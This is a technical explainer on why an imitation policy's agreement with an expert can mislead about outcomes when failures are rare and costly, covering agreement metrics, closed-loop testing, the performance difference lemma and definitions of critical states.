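# Judging imitation policies by agreement with an expert when failures are rare and costly

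## Two ways to score an imitation policy

Imitation learning is a family of methods that use records of an expert's decisions in many situations to train a policy to act as the expert did. The expert is usually a person. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, in every situation. Engineers have trained policies this way to drive vehicles, control robot arms and play games.

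One way to score an imitation policy is to compare its actions with the expert's in each recorded situation. Another is to put the policy in control and measure the outcomes. People usually care about outcomes but often measure only agreement with the expert, so it matters how well agreement predicts good outcomes.

The policy that agrees more closely with the expert can be the one that crashes more often. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) compared two versions of SparseDrive, a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images. The original had learned from ordinary human driving. The adapted version had extra training on 100 artificial emergencies, each with a computed escape manoeuvre. On nuScenes, a public collection of city driving, the original's planned path lay 0.95 metres from the human's at a three-second horizon, and the adapted version's lay 1.62 metres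 away. In NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that puts the car on a collision course with another vehicle, the original crashed in 52.7% of 2,000 runs and the adapted version in 28.2%.

NeuroNCAP contains only emergencies, so we can learn little from its crash figures about a normal commute. The team also chose how long to train the adapted version based on its results in simulation, which probably makes its crash figures look better than they should. On the ordinary recordings, the adapted version's planned path ran into other road users slightly more often than the unadapted version's (0.34% against 0.23% at three seconds). Which version drives better overall depends on how common emergencies are and how much harm a crash does, and path error accounts for neither.

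### States, actions and return

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars or a patient's vital signs. In each state the policy takes an action, which helps determine the next state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a trip or an attempt to pick up a cup. Each action is followed by a reward, a number for how good the immediate result was. The return is the average total reward per episode when the policy itself chooses the actions. If the only reward is 1 for arriving safely, the return is the success rate.

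The expert is whoever or whatever supplies the reference decisions, and is not assumed to be optimal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress that their theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* does not assume this either. Behaviour cloning, the simplest and most widespread form of imitation learning, treats the task as ordinary prediction of what the expert did in each recorded state.

Some notation will save words later. Write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s, and π_E for the expert. An episode lasts H steps, and H is the horizon. With r_h for the reward at step h, the return is

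J(π) = E_π[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H ],

where E_π means the average over episodes in which π picks every action. The value V_π(s) is the reward that π can expect to collect from state s to the end of the episode. The Q-value Q_π(s, a) is the same expectation when the next action is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π takes over afterwards. (The number of steps left counts as part of the state.)

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry, and success is worth 1. If the expert brakes now and drives on, Q_E might be 0.99. If the car holds its speed for one more step before the expert takes over, Q_E might be 0.10. In most states, the difference in Q_E between the expert's action and a plausible mistake is close to zero. Critical states are those where some plausible mistake makes the difference large.

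The last term is the state distribution d_π(s), the share of time steps that a policy π spends in state s when it chooses the actions. Each policy has its own state distribution, and recordings of an expert are samples from the expert's, d_E.

### The agreement metrics

An agreement metric scores how close a policy's actions are to the expert's, state by state. Every such metric starts from N recorded pairs of a state s_i and the expert's action a_i.

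**Match rate** is the share of recorded states in which π(s_i) = a_i. It suits actions chosen from a short list, such as moves in a game. One minus the match rate is the mismatch rate, which the most basic form of behaviour cloning minimises. Every mismatch lowers the match rate by 1/N, whether the policy changed lanes a moment late or drove through a red light. Variation in the expert's choices also lowers the score. If a driver passes parked vans on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that copies those odds perfectly will match only half of the recorded choices.

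**Action error** suits quantities such as steering angles. Mean absolute error averages |π(s_i) − a_i|, and mean squared error averages the square of that difference. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists these two as the most common metrics for networks that drive from raw sensor data. Squaring makes one large error count for more than many small ones, but an error that is large in degrees is not necessarily more harmful. Both metrics also ignore the direction of the error, so two degrees towards the verge scores the same as two degrees towards oncoming traffic. Minimising squared error can even produce an action that no driver chose. If half the drivers steer ten degrees left around a van and half steer ten degrees right, the single angle with the lowest squared error is zero, which would send the car into the van.

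Both averages also weight every time step equally. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot gripper moving a bottle. The grasp is brief and must be precise, but the carrying takes up much of the recording and can safely follow many paths. Most of the squared error therefore comes from the carrying, where the exact path hardly affects success.

**Log loss** applies when the policy gives probabilities. It is the average of −ln π(a_i | s_i), where π(a_i | s_i) is the probability the policy gives the expert's action. The penalty is 0 at probability 1, about 0.105 at 0.9, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. When the expert's choices vary, a policy gets the best attainable average by matching the expert's probabilities, which fixes one fault of the match rate. But log loss does not depend on how the policy divides the remaining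 probability among other actions. Suppose the expert brakes and two policies each do the same with probability 0.9. If one otherwise brakes a little less hard and the other accelerates, both still get a penalty of about 0.105.

**Trajectory displacement** suits policies that output a planned path, a series of T points over the next few seconds. With p̂_t for the planned position and p_t for the expert's, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE), as *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) defines them, are

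ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂_t − p_t‖ and FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖.

ADE scores each position separately, so it misses jerks and impossible accelerations between positions, and FDE scores only the endpoint. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by smoothing the plans of a driving model called VaVAM before the simulated car followed them, keeping each plan's endpoint fixed. ADE changed by three centimetres. The driving score, which combines route completion, safety and comfort and has a maximum of 100, rose from 23.1 to 39.6. With another model, UniAD, smoothing moved the plans three centimetres farther from the human path, yet the score rose from 27.8 to 37.3. Smoothing was bound to help a little because comfort counts towards the score, but VaVAM's score also more than doubled in a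 different simulator that doesn't score comfort.

Zhang and colleagues also report that VaVAM's plans lay closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median distance of 1.2 metres) than in episodes it completed (2.0 metres). That comparison mixes different streets and situations, so it is weaker evidence than the smoothing test.

### Open loop and closed loop

Agreement scores normally come from open-loop evaluation, in which the policy proposes an action for each recorded state and the evaluator scores it. The next state is always the one that followed the expert's action, whatever the policy proposed. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's own action leads to the next state. For example, if a driving policy steers slightly left, the next frame in an open-loop test still shows the human's car in the middle of the lane, while in a closed-loop test the car is further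 left and the policy has to choose its next action from there.

An open-loop score is an average over d_E, whereas the return depends on d_π. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list this difference first among the reasons the two kinds of test disagree. They add that open-loop metrics penalize valid alternatives to what the expert did, that other road users usually don't react to the vehicle in open-loop tests, and that the controller that turns a plan into steering can change the result. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop scores are auxiliary indicators, since they don't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

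*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares three steering policies for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars. One policy was trained only on recordings of human drivers. The other two were trained in simulators built from real driving data, where their steering affected what happened next. On 1,500 held-out recordings, the policy trained only on recordings had the lowest error, 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394. But it passed only 5 of 24 closed-loop tests of whether the car settles into its lane from a small offset, while both of the others passed all 24. The differences in error are small and the tests cover only steering, but choosing by error alone would have selected the policy that failed most of the lane tests.

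More imitation training can lower the closed-loop score while raising agreement with the expert. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) further trained a driving model called LTFv6 by behaviour cloning on human drives through the simulator's training scenes. On held-out scenes, its ADE over three seconds fell from 4.34 metres to 0.60. Its closed-loop score, in which any scene with an at-fault crash or a departure from the road or route counts as zero, fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. Training on states the model itself reached gave a worse ADE than cloning, 1.67 metres, but a higher score, 41.8%. The same cloning raised the score of another model, VaVAM, from 3.9% to 25.2%, though cloning still came last among the three training methods compared.

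Closed-loop scores also have faults. Most come from simulators, and in many of these the other cars replay a recording and do not react. The score therefore estimates the return in the simulator, which may differ from the return on the road. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop evaluation the more faithful measure of driving but slightly overstates its limits in saying that safety confines it to simulation. Goff and colleagues ran their two practised policies on real roads, with human drivers supervising, for more than 87,000 trips.

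An agreement metric computed in closed loop does not necessarily measure return. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), for example, computes average displacement error (ADE) on the path the policy actually drove, and treats the result as a measure of how human-like the behaviour is.

### Estimating, ranking and choosing

Whether an agreement metric is good enough depends on what it is used for. Deciding whether any policy is fit to deploy requires an *estimate* of return, precise enough to distinguish a car that crashes once in a thousand trips from one that crashes once in a million. Someone who can test only a few candidates needs a *ranking*, and someone about to ship needs to *choose* a single policy.

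*π2vec* (2023) uses absolute error to measure how well a method estimates policies' returns, rank correlation to measure how well it ranks the policies, and regret to measure how well it chooses one. A 97% match rate with the expert is not in units of return, so it cannot estimate return on its own. It may still rank or choose policies well, because scores for picking a policy need only correlate with true performance, as *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out in a medical setting.

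Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho (ρ), measures how far two scores put the same policies in the same order, from −1 for exact reversal to +1 for perfect agreement. For n policies without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a policy's two rank positions. (For an error, where lower is better, flip the sign first.) Selection regret is the return lost by deploying the policy a metric prefers instead of the best one available. Here are four invented policies, with return as the percentage of trips completed safely.

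| Policy | Match rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 60 |
| B | 95% | 95 |
| C | 90% | 55 |
| D | 80% | 40 |

The two columns differ only in the order of A and B. Each is off by one place, so Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which most people would call a strong correlation. Yet choosing the policy with the highest match rate still selects A, with a regret of 95 − 60 = 35 points. A metric that ordered the policies B, A, D, C would also have a ρ of 0.8, but choosing by it would select B, with zero regret. Rank correlation treats a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom and ignores the size of the gaps between returns. A poor correlation can therefore be nearly harmless. If all four returns were within half a point of each other, a metric could rank the policies exactly backwards and the regret would be at most half a point.

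Huang and colleagues found a mild version of this with robot policies. They compared five policies that differed in the size of the network part that outputs movements. Plain squared error and a variant restricted to the decisive moments both reached a rank correlation of 0.70 with success, but only the variant identified the best policy. The policy selected by plain error succeeded 2.92 percentage points less often.

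An accurate estimate of return serves all three purposes. If every estimate is within ε of the true return, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best policy. The worst case occurs when the chosen policy is overrated by ε and the best is underrated by ε. But a metric can identify the best policy every time and still give no information about the crash rate.

A metric can be less accurate if it is used only to choose a shortlist. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines regret@k as the gap between the best policy overall and the best among the k that a metric ranks highest. In the table, regret@1 is 35, and regret@2 is zero because the top two include B. Closed-loop tests of A and B would then show which is better.

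Developers often use agreement to make finer choices, such as how long to train. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of relying more or less on human recordings. Of these, training longer on the recordings gave the lowest displacement error but added the most at-fault failures, although the change in overall driving score was within the noise.

### Why use agreement at all

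Agreement metrics remain attractive despite these results, largely because they are more practical than closed-loop tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that a closed-loop test takes hours per model and gives results that vary between runs, while an open-loop test is orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly repeatable. Testing on robots is even harder. Huang and colleagues describe physical trials as expensive, hard to reproduce in another laboratory and usually too few to separate similar policies. With a fixed set of recordings, every laboratory can test its policies on the same data.

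Measuring how often an untried policy agrees with experts is also safe, because it doesn't require letting the policy drive a car or prescribe a drug.

Measuring agreement also requires no reward function. To compute a return, someone must first decide how bad a scraped bumper is compared with a late arrival, or how to weigh a week of life against a week of nausea. Foster and colleagues cite the difficulty of writing such rewards as a main motive for imitation learning, since demonstrating a robotic grasp is simple but specifying a reward that produces one can be hard. An agreement metric takes the expert's choices as the standard, including the mistakes, so a policy scores lower if it brakes where the expert should have braked but didn't.

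## How disagreements with the expert add up to lost return

Some disagreements with the expert reduce return, but many do not. The performance difference lemma expresses the exact gap between the expert's return and the policy's as a sum of the return lost at each step of an episode. The match rate is also calculated from individual steps, so we can compare the two term by term.

### The performance difference lemma

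The disagreement cost of an action is the return lost by taking it instead of the expert's action, if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For action a in state s it is

c(s, a) = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a).

According to the lemma, these costs add up to the whole return gap:

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_π[ c(s_1, a_1) + c(s_2, a_2) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ].

The average runs over episodes in which the policy π picks every action. The two sides are exactly equal, for any pair of policies.

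In the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped lorry, Q_E was 0.99 for braking and 0.10 for holding speed one more step. Suppose the episode starts there and the policy never brakes. Its first step loses 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 of expected return. Even the expert would now succeed only one time in ten, and holding speed again loses the remaining 0.10. Later steps lose nothing because no chance of success remains. The total loss is 0.99, the gap between the expert's return of 0.99 and the policy's return of 0. The second mistake is the same action as the first but loses much less, because the first had already removed most of the chance of success.

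Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the shortest proof. Imagine a series of hybrid drivers. Hybrid number t lets the policy choose the first t actions and then hands over to the expert for the rest of the episode. Hybrid 0 is therefore the expert and hybrid H is the policy, so the return gap is the sum of the differences between neighbouring hybrids:

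J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_t [ J(hybrid t−1) − J(hybrid t) ], for t = 1 to H.

Neighbouring hybrids t−1 and t both follow the policy for the first t−1 steps, so they collect the same rewards on average over those steps and reach each state s_t equally often. At step t, hybrid t−1 switches to the expert, whose expected return from there is V_E(s_t). Hybrid t takes the policy's action a_t before switching to the expert, which gives an expected return of Q_E(s_t, a_t). The difference between their expected returns is therefore the average of V_E(s_t) − Q_E(s_t, a_t), which is the disagreement cost at step t. Adding up the steps gives the lemma. The states have to be ones the policy itself reaches because every hybrid follows the policy until it switches to the expert.

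The lemma is usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002). Their paper, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proves it for tasks without a fixed end, where a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t for some γ below 1. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves the fixed-length version for policies that imitate a neural network. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) also credits a 1960 work by Howard.

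The proof does not require a good expert. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) applies the lemma with an "expert" that may be any policy, even the learner's own starting policy. If the expert is optimal, no action can beat its choice, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* states as a basic property of optimal policies. No disagreement cost is then negative. If the expert is fallible, some costs are negative, because a policy can gain return by not copying a mistake.

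The expert's choices may also vary. In that case V_E(s) is an average over the expert's own actions, and Viano and colleagues write the average cost in state s as

Σ_a ( π_E(a | s) − π(a | s) ) Q_E(s, a).

Suppose both routes have a Q-value of 0.99 for the driver who passes parked vans on either side equally often. A policy that always goes left loses 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.99 = 0 in Q-value, though it matches only half the recorded choices. Driving straight into the van has a Q-value of 0, so a policy that does this loses 0.99.

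Each disagreement cost is calculated as if the expert were about to take over, which never happens when the policy drives alone, so a low cost at one step doesn't show that the step was wise for this policy. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver choosing between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. Suppose the expert would earn a return of 1 on the short road and 0.9 on the long one, and the learner always falls off the short one. Turning onto the short road costs nothing, since the expert would drive it safely, and the full cost of 1 arrives later, when the car goes over the edge. Turning onto the long road costs 0.1 at the junction and nothing afterwards. The totals, 1 and 0.1, rank the two plans correctly, but a learner that chose the action with the lowest cost at the junction would take the road it can't drive. The lemma therefore needs the sum of the costs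 over all steps.

The return lost to a disagreement is also slow to measure. To estimate it, Ross and Bagnell let the policy run up to a random step, try an action there, hand control to the expert and record how the episode turns out. Each estimate takes up to a full episode, whereas an expert who only says what they would have done can label every step.

### What the match rate leaves out

The mismatch rate and the return gap are both averages over states, so it helps to put them side by side.

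| | What each disagreement adds | Whose states it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate, as usually measured | 1, whatever the consequences | the expert's |
| Return gap | its disagreement cost | the policy's |

Behaviour cloning makes the same two choices in training. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it uses equal weights, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out that it relies on the expert's states.

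If the expert always picks the same action in a given state, steps on which the policy agrees cost nothing. The lemma then splits into two factors:

return gap = (disagreements per episode) × (average cost of a disagreement),

with both factors measured on the policy's own states. A match rate measured on those states gives the first factor and no information about the second. Suppose one policy disagrees with the expert half as often as another. It still has the lower return if its disagreements are, on average, more than twice as costly.

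Measuring agreement in the states the policy itself reaches therefore fixes only one of the two faults, and it can even favor a disastrous policy. Ross and Bagnell's example is a car learning to drive along the edge of a cliff. The training method is DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in each state the learner reaches. DAgger counts all disagreements equally. If the car drives off the edge at once, the expert may then be very easy to imitate, because the only thing left to do is go straight. In a hypothetical 100-step episode, a policy that goes over the cliff early might disagree with the expert once and score 99%, while a policy that stays on the road but steers a little differently from the expert on 20 harmless steps would score 80%.

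The weights can also penalise a policy for differences that don't matter. Viano and colleagues built an artificial environment with a huge number of equally good policies, one of which the expert follows. They compared DAgger, which tries to copy the expert's choice everywhere, with their own method, OVI, which uses the expert's answers to learn which actions are valuable. OVI closed the return gap much faster, but the distribution of its episodes stayed as far from the expert's as at the start, while DAgger's moved steadily closer. This proves that a policy can match an expert's return without behaving like the expert, but because the team designed the environment to have so many equally good policies, we can't infer how often real tasks are like this.

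There is also a version of the lemma that uses the expert's states. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, set out both directions. The second is

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_{π_E}[ Σ_h ( Q_π(s_h, a_h) − V_π(s_h) ) ],

where the expert now picks the actions a_h, and the values assume that the learner takes over afterwards. This looks like good news for anyone with a set of recordings, since the states are already there. But it requires the learner's Q-values, which depend on what the learner would do in states that may not be in the recordings. The expert's states with the expert's Q-values would be the most convenient combination, and in general they do not add up to the return gap, because they leave out what the policy does in states the expert never visits. Kakade and Langford call the underlying problem a measure mismatch: an advantage that is small on average over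 one policy's states can be large over another's.

### Two policies and one critical step

An invented example separates the question of how to weight disagreements from the question of whether to measure them in states the expert visits or states the imitator visits. Each episode lasts 100 steps and normally has a return of 1. Two per cent of episodes contain one critical step, at which any action except the expert's reduces the return to 0. Other errors change neither the return nor the states that follow. The expert's return is always 1.

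Policy A agrees with the expert at every step except the critical ones, where it is always wrong. There are 0.02 critical steps per episode, or one in every 5,000 steps, so A's match rate is 99.98%. It fails in 2% of episodes and has a return of 0.98.

Policy B is always right at critical steps and wrong on 10% of the others. Its match rate is about 90% and its return is 1.00.

The lemma gives the same answer. A disagrees with the expert 0.02 times per episode and loses 1 unit of return each time, so its gap is 0.02. B disagrees about ten times per episode but loses no return, so its gap is 0.

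Suppose that the critical mistake kills someone, and that the designers set the return of such an episode at −1,000. Each of A's mistakes now lowers the return by 1,001, because the episode would otherwise have returned 1. A's gap therefore grows from 0.02 to 0.02 × 1,001 = 20.02, and its return is 1 − 20.02 = −19.02. Both match rates stay the same, because neither policy's actions have changed.

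| Policy | Match rate | Return if failure pays 0 | Return if failure pays −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.98% | 0.98 | −19.02 |
| B | 90.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

It is worth writing this out for any policy. Let q be its error rate at critical steps, p its error rate at all other steps, and L the cost of a critical mistake. Then

match rate = 1 − 0.9998p − 0.0002q, and return = 1 − 0.02qL.

The match rate depends almost entirely on p, and the return depends only on q. Eliminating all of A's fatal errors would raise its match rate by 0.02 percentage points, which most evaluators would dismiss as noise. If the test set has only ten recorded episodes, there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of them contains a critical step, in which case A scores 100%.

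The example doesn't require B to be flawless at critical steps. A policy that errs on 10% of all steps, critical ones included, has a match rate of 90% and a return of 0.998 when the reward for failure is 0. When that reward is −1,000, its return is about −1.00, far better than A's. It is still a terrible policy, since a car that stayed parked would have a return of 0, and the match rate doesn't show this either.

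B can also stay ahead of A when ordinary errors reduce return. If each one reduced it by a small amount, B would lose about ten times that amount per episode. B stays ahead as long as each ordinary error reduces return by less than 0.002 with the less severe failure, or by less than about 2 with the more severe one. The second threshold is twice the return of a whole successful episode.

Log loss would usually give the same wrong ranking. Suppose A gives the expert's action a probability of 0.01 at critical steps and 1 everywhere else, while B gives it 0.9 at ordinary steps and 1 at critical ones. A's loss at a critical step is about 4.6, but its average over all steps is 0.0009, compared with 0.105 for B. The ranking would flip only if A gave the expert's action a probability below roughly 10^−229 at critical steps. A probability of zero would flip it, because the loss would be infinite,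 provided the recordings contain a critical step.

### A formal counterexample

For simplicity, the example above has A and B meet the same situations whatever they do. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar reversal in a task where the policy's actions determine which state it reaches next. The expert in that task is optimal, and they measure each policy's error rate on the states that policy visits, so a difference in state distributions can't explain the reversal.

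Their task works like a corridor whose size depends on a whole number k, and k = 3 is enough to see what happens. The corridor then has seven positions, numbered −3 to 3. The policy starts at 0, has 12 steps, and can move left or right. At position −2 it can also go down into a room that gives a reward of 12. The right-hand end, position 3, gives a little less, say 11.5, and the left-hand end, position −3, gives nothing. The episode is over once the policy leaves the room or either end.

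The expert walks left from 0 to −2, goes down and collects 12. Even from position 2 it would turn round and walk back, because 12 steps are enough to reach the room and the room gives slightly more than the right-hand end. We can compare two very simple policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

| Step | Always-left is at | Expert would go | Cost | Always-right is at | Expert would go | Cost |
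|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | 0 | 0 | left | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | left | 0 | 1 | left | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | down | 12 | 2 | left | 0.5 |
| 4 | −3 | left | 0 | 3 | right | 0 |

(At each end of the corridor only one action is available, so both policies agree with the expert on the last step.)

Always-left disagrees with the expert on one step out of four and has a return of 0. It follows the expert up to the door, then walks past it. Always-right disagrees on three steps out of four and has a return of 11.5. Its first two disagreements lose no return because the expert could still turn back, and the third loses only the difference between the two prizes. The losses add up to 12 for always-left and 0.5 for always-right, as the lemma requires. An evaluator with recordings would score the two policies on the expert's states, which makes the match rate even more misleading. The expert makes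 its choices at positions 0, −1 and −2, where always-left agrees two times out of three and always-right never does.

A longer corridor makes the contrast as extreme as one likes. The number of steps available is T = 3(k + 1), the room pays T, and the right-hand end pays T − α for some constant α between 0 and 1. With k = 99, always-left disagrees on one of its 100 moves and earns 0, while always-right disagrees on 99 of its 100 moves and, with α still at 0.5, earns 299.5 out of a possible 300. In the general theorem, always-left's error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/T while its average cost per step stays constant. For always-right it is the other way round. (The published proof gives always-right an error rate of 1 − 1/T. This is too high, since the policy acts on only k + 1 of the T steps, and the correct figure is k/T, or just under a third in a long corridor. The theorem survives the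 correction.)

### How far the counterexample generalises

The theorem shows that a reversal is possible but doesn't estimate how often one happens. Its most important assumption is that there are only two candidate policies and neither is the expert. If an exact copy of the expert were a candidate, it would have no disagreements and no return gap, and choosing by match rate would select it. Choosing by match rate can fail when every candidate makes some mistakes, because the match rate counts mistakes but doesn't measure how much return each one loses.

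A learner can end up in that position when its policies are too simple to reproduce the expert's. Bastani and colleagues wanted small decision trees, whose behaviour a computer can verify, and they used the counterexample to motivate a method for extracting such trees that gives more weight to more harmful disagreements. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) tested how much small trees lose by imitating. It compared the tree with the best possible return for a given size with trees that Bastani and colleagues' method had extracted from an optimal policy. The imitating trees did significantly worse, which Vos and Verwer attributed to the trees using their few branches on states they would never reach. In 8 of 13 environments, a directly optimised tree with only seven decision points came close to the best policy of any size, so imitation often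 missed a good small policy. The imitation method already weights disagreements by harm, so equal weighting can't be the whole explanation. The environments were also small and fully known, because the exact solution required it.

This argument applies less to training large neural networks, because they can represent far more complicated policies, but it still applies to evaluation. When an evaluator compares five finished driving policies, none of them is a perfect copy of the human driver, however large the networks are, so the evaluator has to decide which policy's mistakes are least bad.

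The counterexample also needs a single step that can forfeit almost all the return, which is realistic for many tasks. Bastani and colleagues mention cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. Once the pole falls, all later reward is lost, so the loss from that mistake grows with the length of the episode. Swamy and colleagues use a simpler example called CLIFF, in which one wrong action traps the policy in a bad state permanently. A policy that makes this mistake at the start with probability ε, and makes no other mistakes, loses about εT over T steps. With ε = 0.02 and T = 100, it disagrees with the expert once every 50 episodes on average and loses an average of 2 per episode. If the expert could recover from any mistake with little loss of reward, the policy's loss would also be small, and some bounds on the return gap use this.

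The other features of the corridor matter less. Its moves have certain outcomes, but the lemma holds equally when outcomes are random. Always-right does so well because the second prize is almost as large as the first. If the right-hand end paid only 1, always-right would still beat always-left, by 1 to 0, while disagreeing three times as often. (The expert's route would not change.)

In practice, the ranking depends on whether the candidates differ in the average return lost per disagreement. If they all divide their errors between critical and harmless states in the same proportions, that average is about the same for each, and the policy that disagrees with the expert least often in the states it visits has the highest return. Equal proportions are plausible for policies that differ only in how much data they learned from, but much less plausible when one policy has had special training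 for critical states. This was the case with the two versions of SparseDrive, only one of which had trained on emergencies.

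## What makes a state critical

An evaluator has to decide which states are critical before checking whether policies divide their errors differently between critical and harmless states. Researchers have proposed several formulas for identifying critical states, and these can select different states because they account for different mistakes.

### Four definitions

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how one game-playing program could teach another with a limited amount of advice. They saved the advice for states where the best and worst actions had very different Q-values, as measured by

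max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same formula to select clips of programs playing Pac-Man. Viewers picked the better of two programs more often after watching these clips than after watching random ones.

This formula depends on the worst action, even if no policy would take it. A car can almost always swerve off the road, so nearly every moment of driving would count as critical. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the formula has this weakness in tasks with many possible actions.

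Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one:

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a),

where |A| is the number of actions. This is the average loss from choosing at random for one step instead of taking the best action, so a single disastrous action among many harmless ones counts for little.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) shows that the variance of the Q-values can be a misleading alternative. In one state, the best of 21 actions earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100. In another, the 21 actions earn −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100. Compared with the best action, a random choice loses about 190 on average in the first state and 100 in the second, but the variance is higher in the second state (about 3,667, versus 1,814 in the first).

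Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, consider how many actions are good enough. They call a state non-critical if a large set of actions satisfies

max_a′ Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε/H,

where Q* is the Q-value when an optimal policy takes over and ε sets the tolerance. (The remaining actions all cost roughly the same larger amount.) They don't specify how large the set has to be.

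Ciftci and colleagues consider only small errors. Their measure, SCRIM (short for State CRIticality Measure), is the most return that an error of limited size can lose:

C_b(s) = max over |δ| ≤ b of [ Q(s, a_E) − Q(s, a_E + δ) ],

where a_E is the expert's action, δ is the error and b is the largest error allowed.

If the expert is optimal and takes over afterwards, all four definitions summarise the same set of disagreement costs. Best minus worst is the largest cost, and best minus average is the mean cost. Kumar and colleagues' definition depends on how many costs are small, and SCRIM is the largest cost among actions close to the expert's.

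An invented example shows how much the summaries can differ. A car has five steering positions, and each position's Q-value is the chance of finishing the trip safely.

| State | Hard left | Left | Straight | Right | Hard right | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch on the left | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | straight |
| Right-hand bend | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | right |
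| Narrow lane | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | straight |
| Parked van ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | left |

Suppose "good enough" means within 0.05 of the best action, and a small error means steering one position away from the expert's choice.

| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Good-enough actions | Worst small error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch on the left | **1.00** | 0.20 | 4 | 0.00 |
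| Right-hand bend | 0.80 | **0.48** | 2 | 0.80 |
| Narrow lane | 0.10 | 0.08 | **1** | 0.10 |
| Parked van ahead | 0.90 | 0.18 | 4 | **0.90** |

Each measure ranks a different state as most critical (in bold). The ditch is the most critical state by best minus worst but the least critical by SCRIM, because only a violent swerve would put the car in it. The narrow lane has just one good-enough action, but no action there is more than 0.10 worse than the best one.

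The best measure depends on the errors that policies make. An imitation policy rarely acts at random, so the average over all actions is a poor guide to its mistakes. Small errors are more typical, and a policy that averages the left and right routes round a van will make the kind of error that SCRIM detects. But SCRIM would not detect the error if a policy mistook the ditch for a turning.

### Rare, difficult, uncertain and hopeless states

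Critical states are often rare, but they don't have to be. Kumar and colleagues treat rarity as a separate condition, which caps the share of time any policy spends in critical states at p_c. In their navigation example, many directions will do on open ground but a narrow doorway requires a specific action, so p_c is small. In cliffwalk, a standard test along the edge of a cliff, one wrong step anywhere means a fall, so every state is critical. Rare states aren't always critical either. A driver may see a hot-air balloon land in a distant field only once, but it doesn't affect how they should steer.

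Kumar and colleagues use p_c to compare behaviour cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings that include rewards and so doesn't have to copy the expert. They prove that if p_c is 1/H, or roughly one critical step per episode, a suitable offline method does at least as well as cloning, up to constant factors. In non-critical states, the offline method soon learns from the rewards that many actions are good enough, while cloning is still trained to reproduce the expert's exact choices. In critical states, the two do equally well. But the proof assumes that the recordings contain every action in every state a minimum number of times, which is unlikely if they come from an expert.

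Their experiments gave mixed results. On a robot task called open-grasp, offline learning from expert recordings succeeded 52% of the time with careful tuning and 23% without it, compared with 33% for cloning. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, cloning did slightly better, at 86% against 79%. The team didn't measure p_c in these tasks, so we can't tell whether having few critical states explains the gains.

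A critical state isn't necessarily difficult. Braking for a stopped lorry is critical but easy, while predicting which side of a van a driver will pass on can be impossible, though the choice makes no difference to safety. Ciftci and colleagues found that a cloned cube-stacking policy made larger errors in more critical states, but a peg-insertion policy was already accurate in its critical states.

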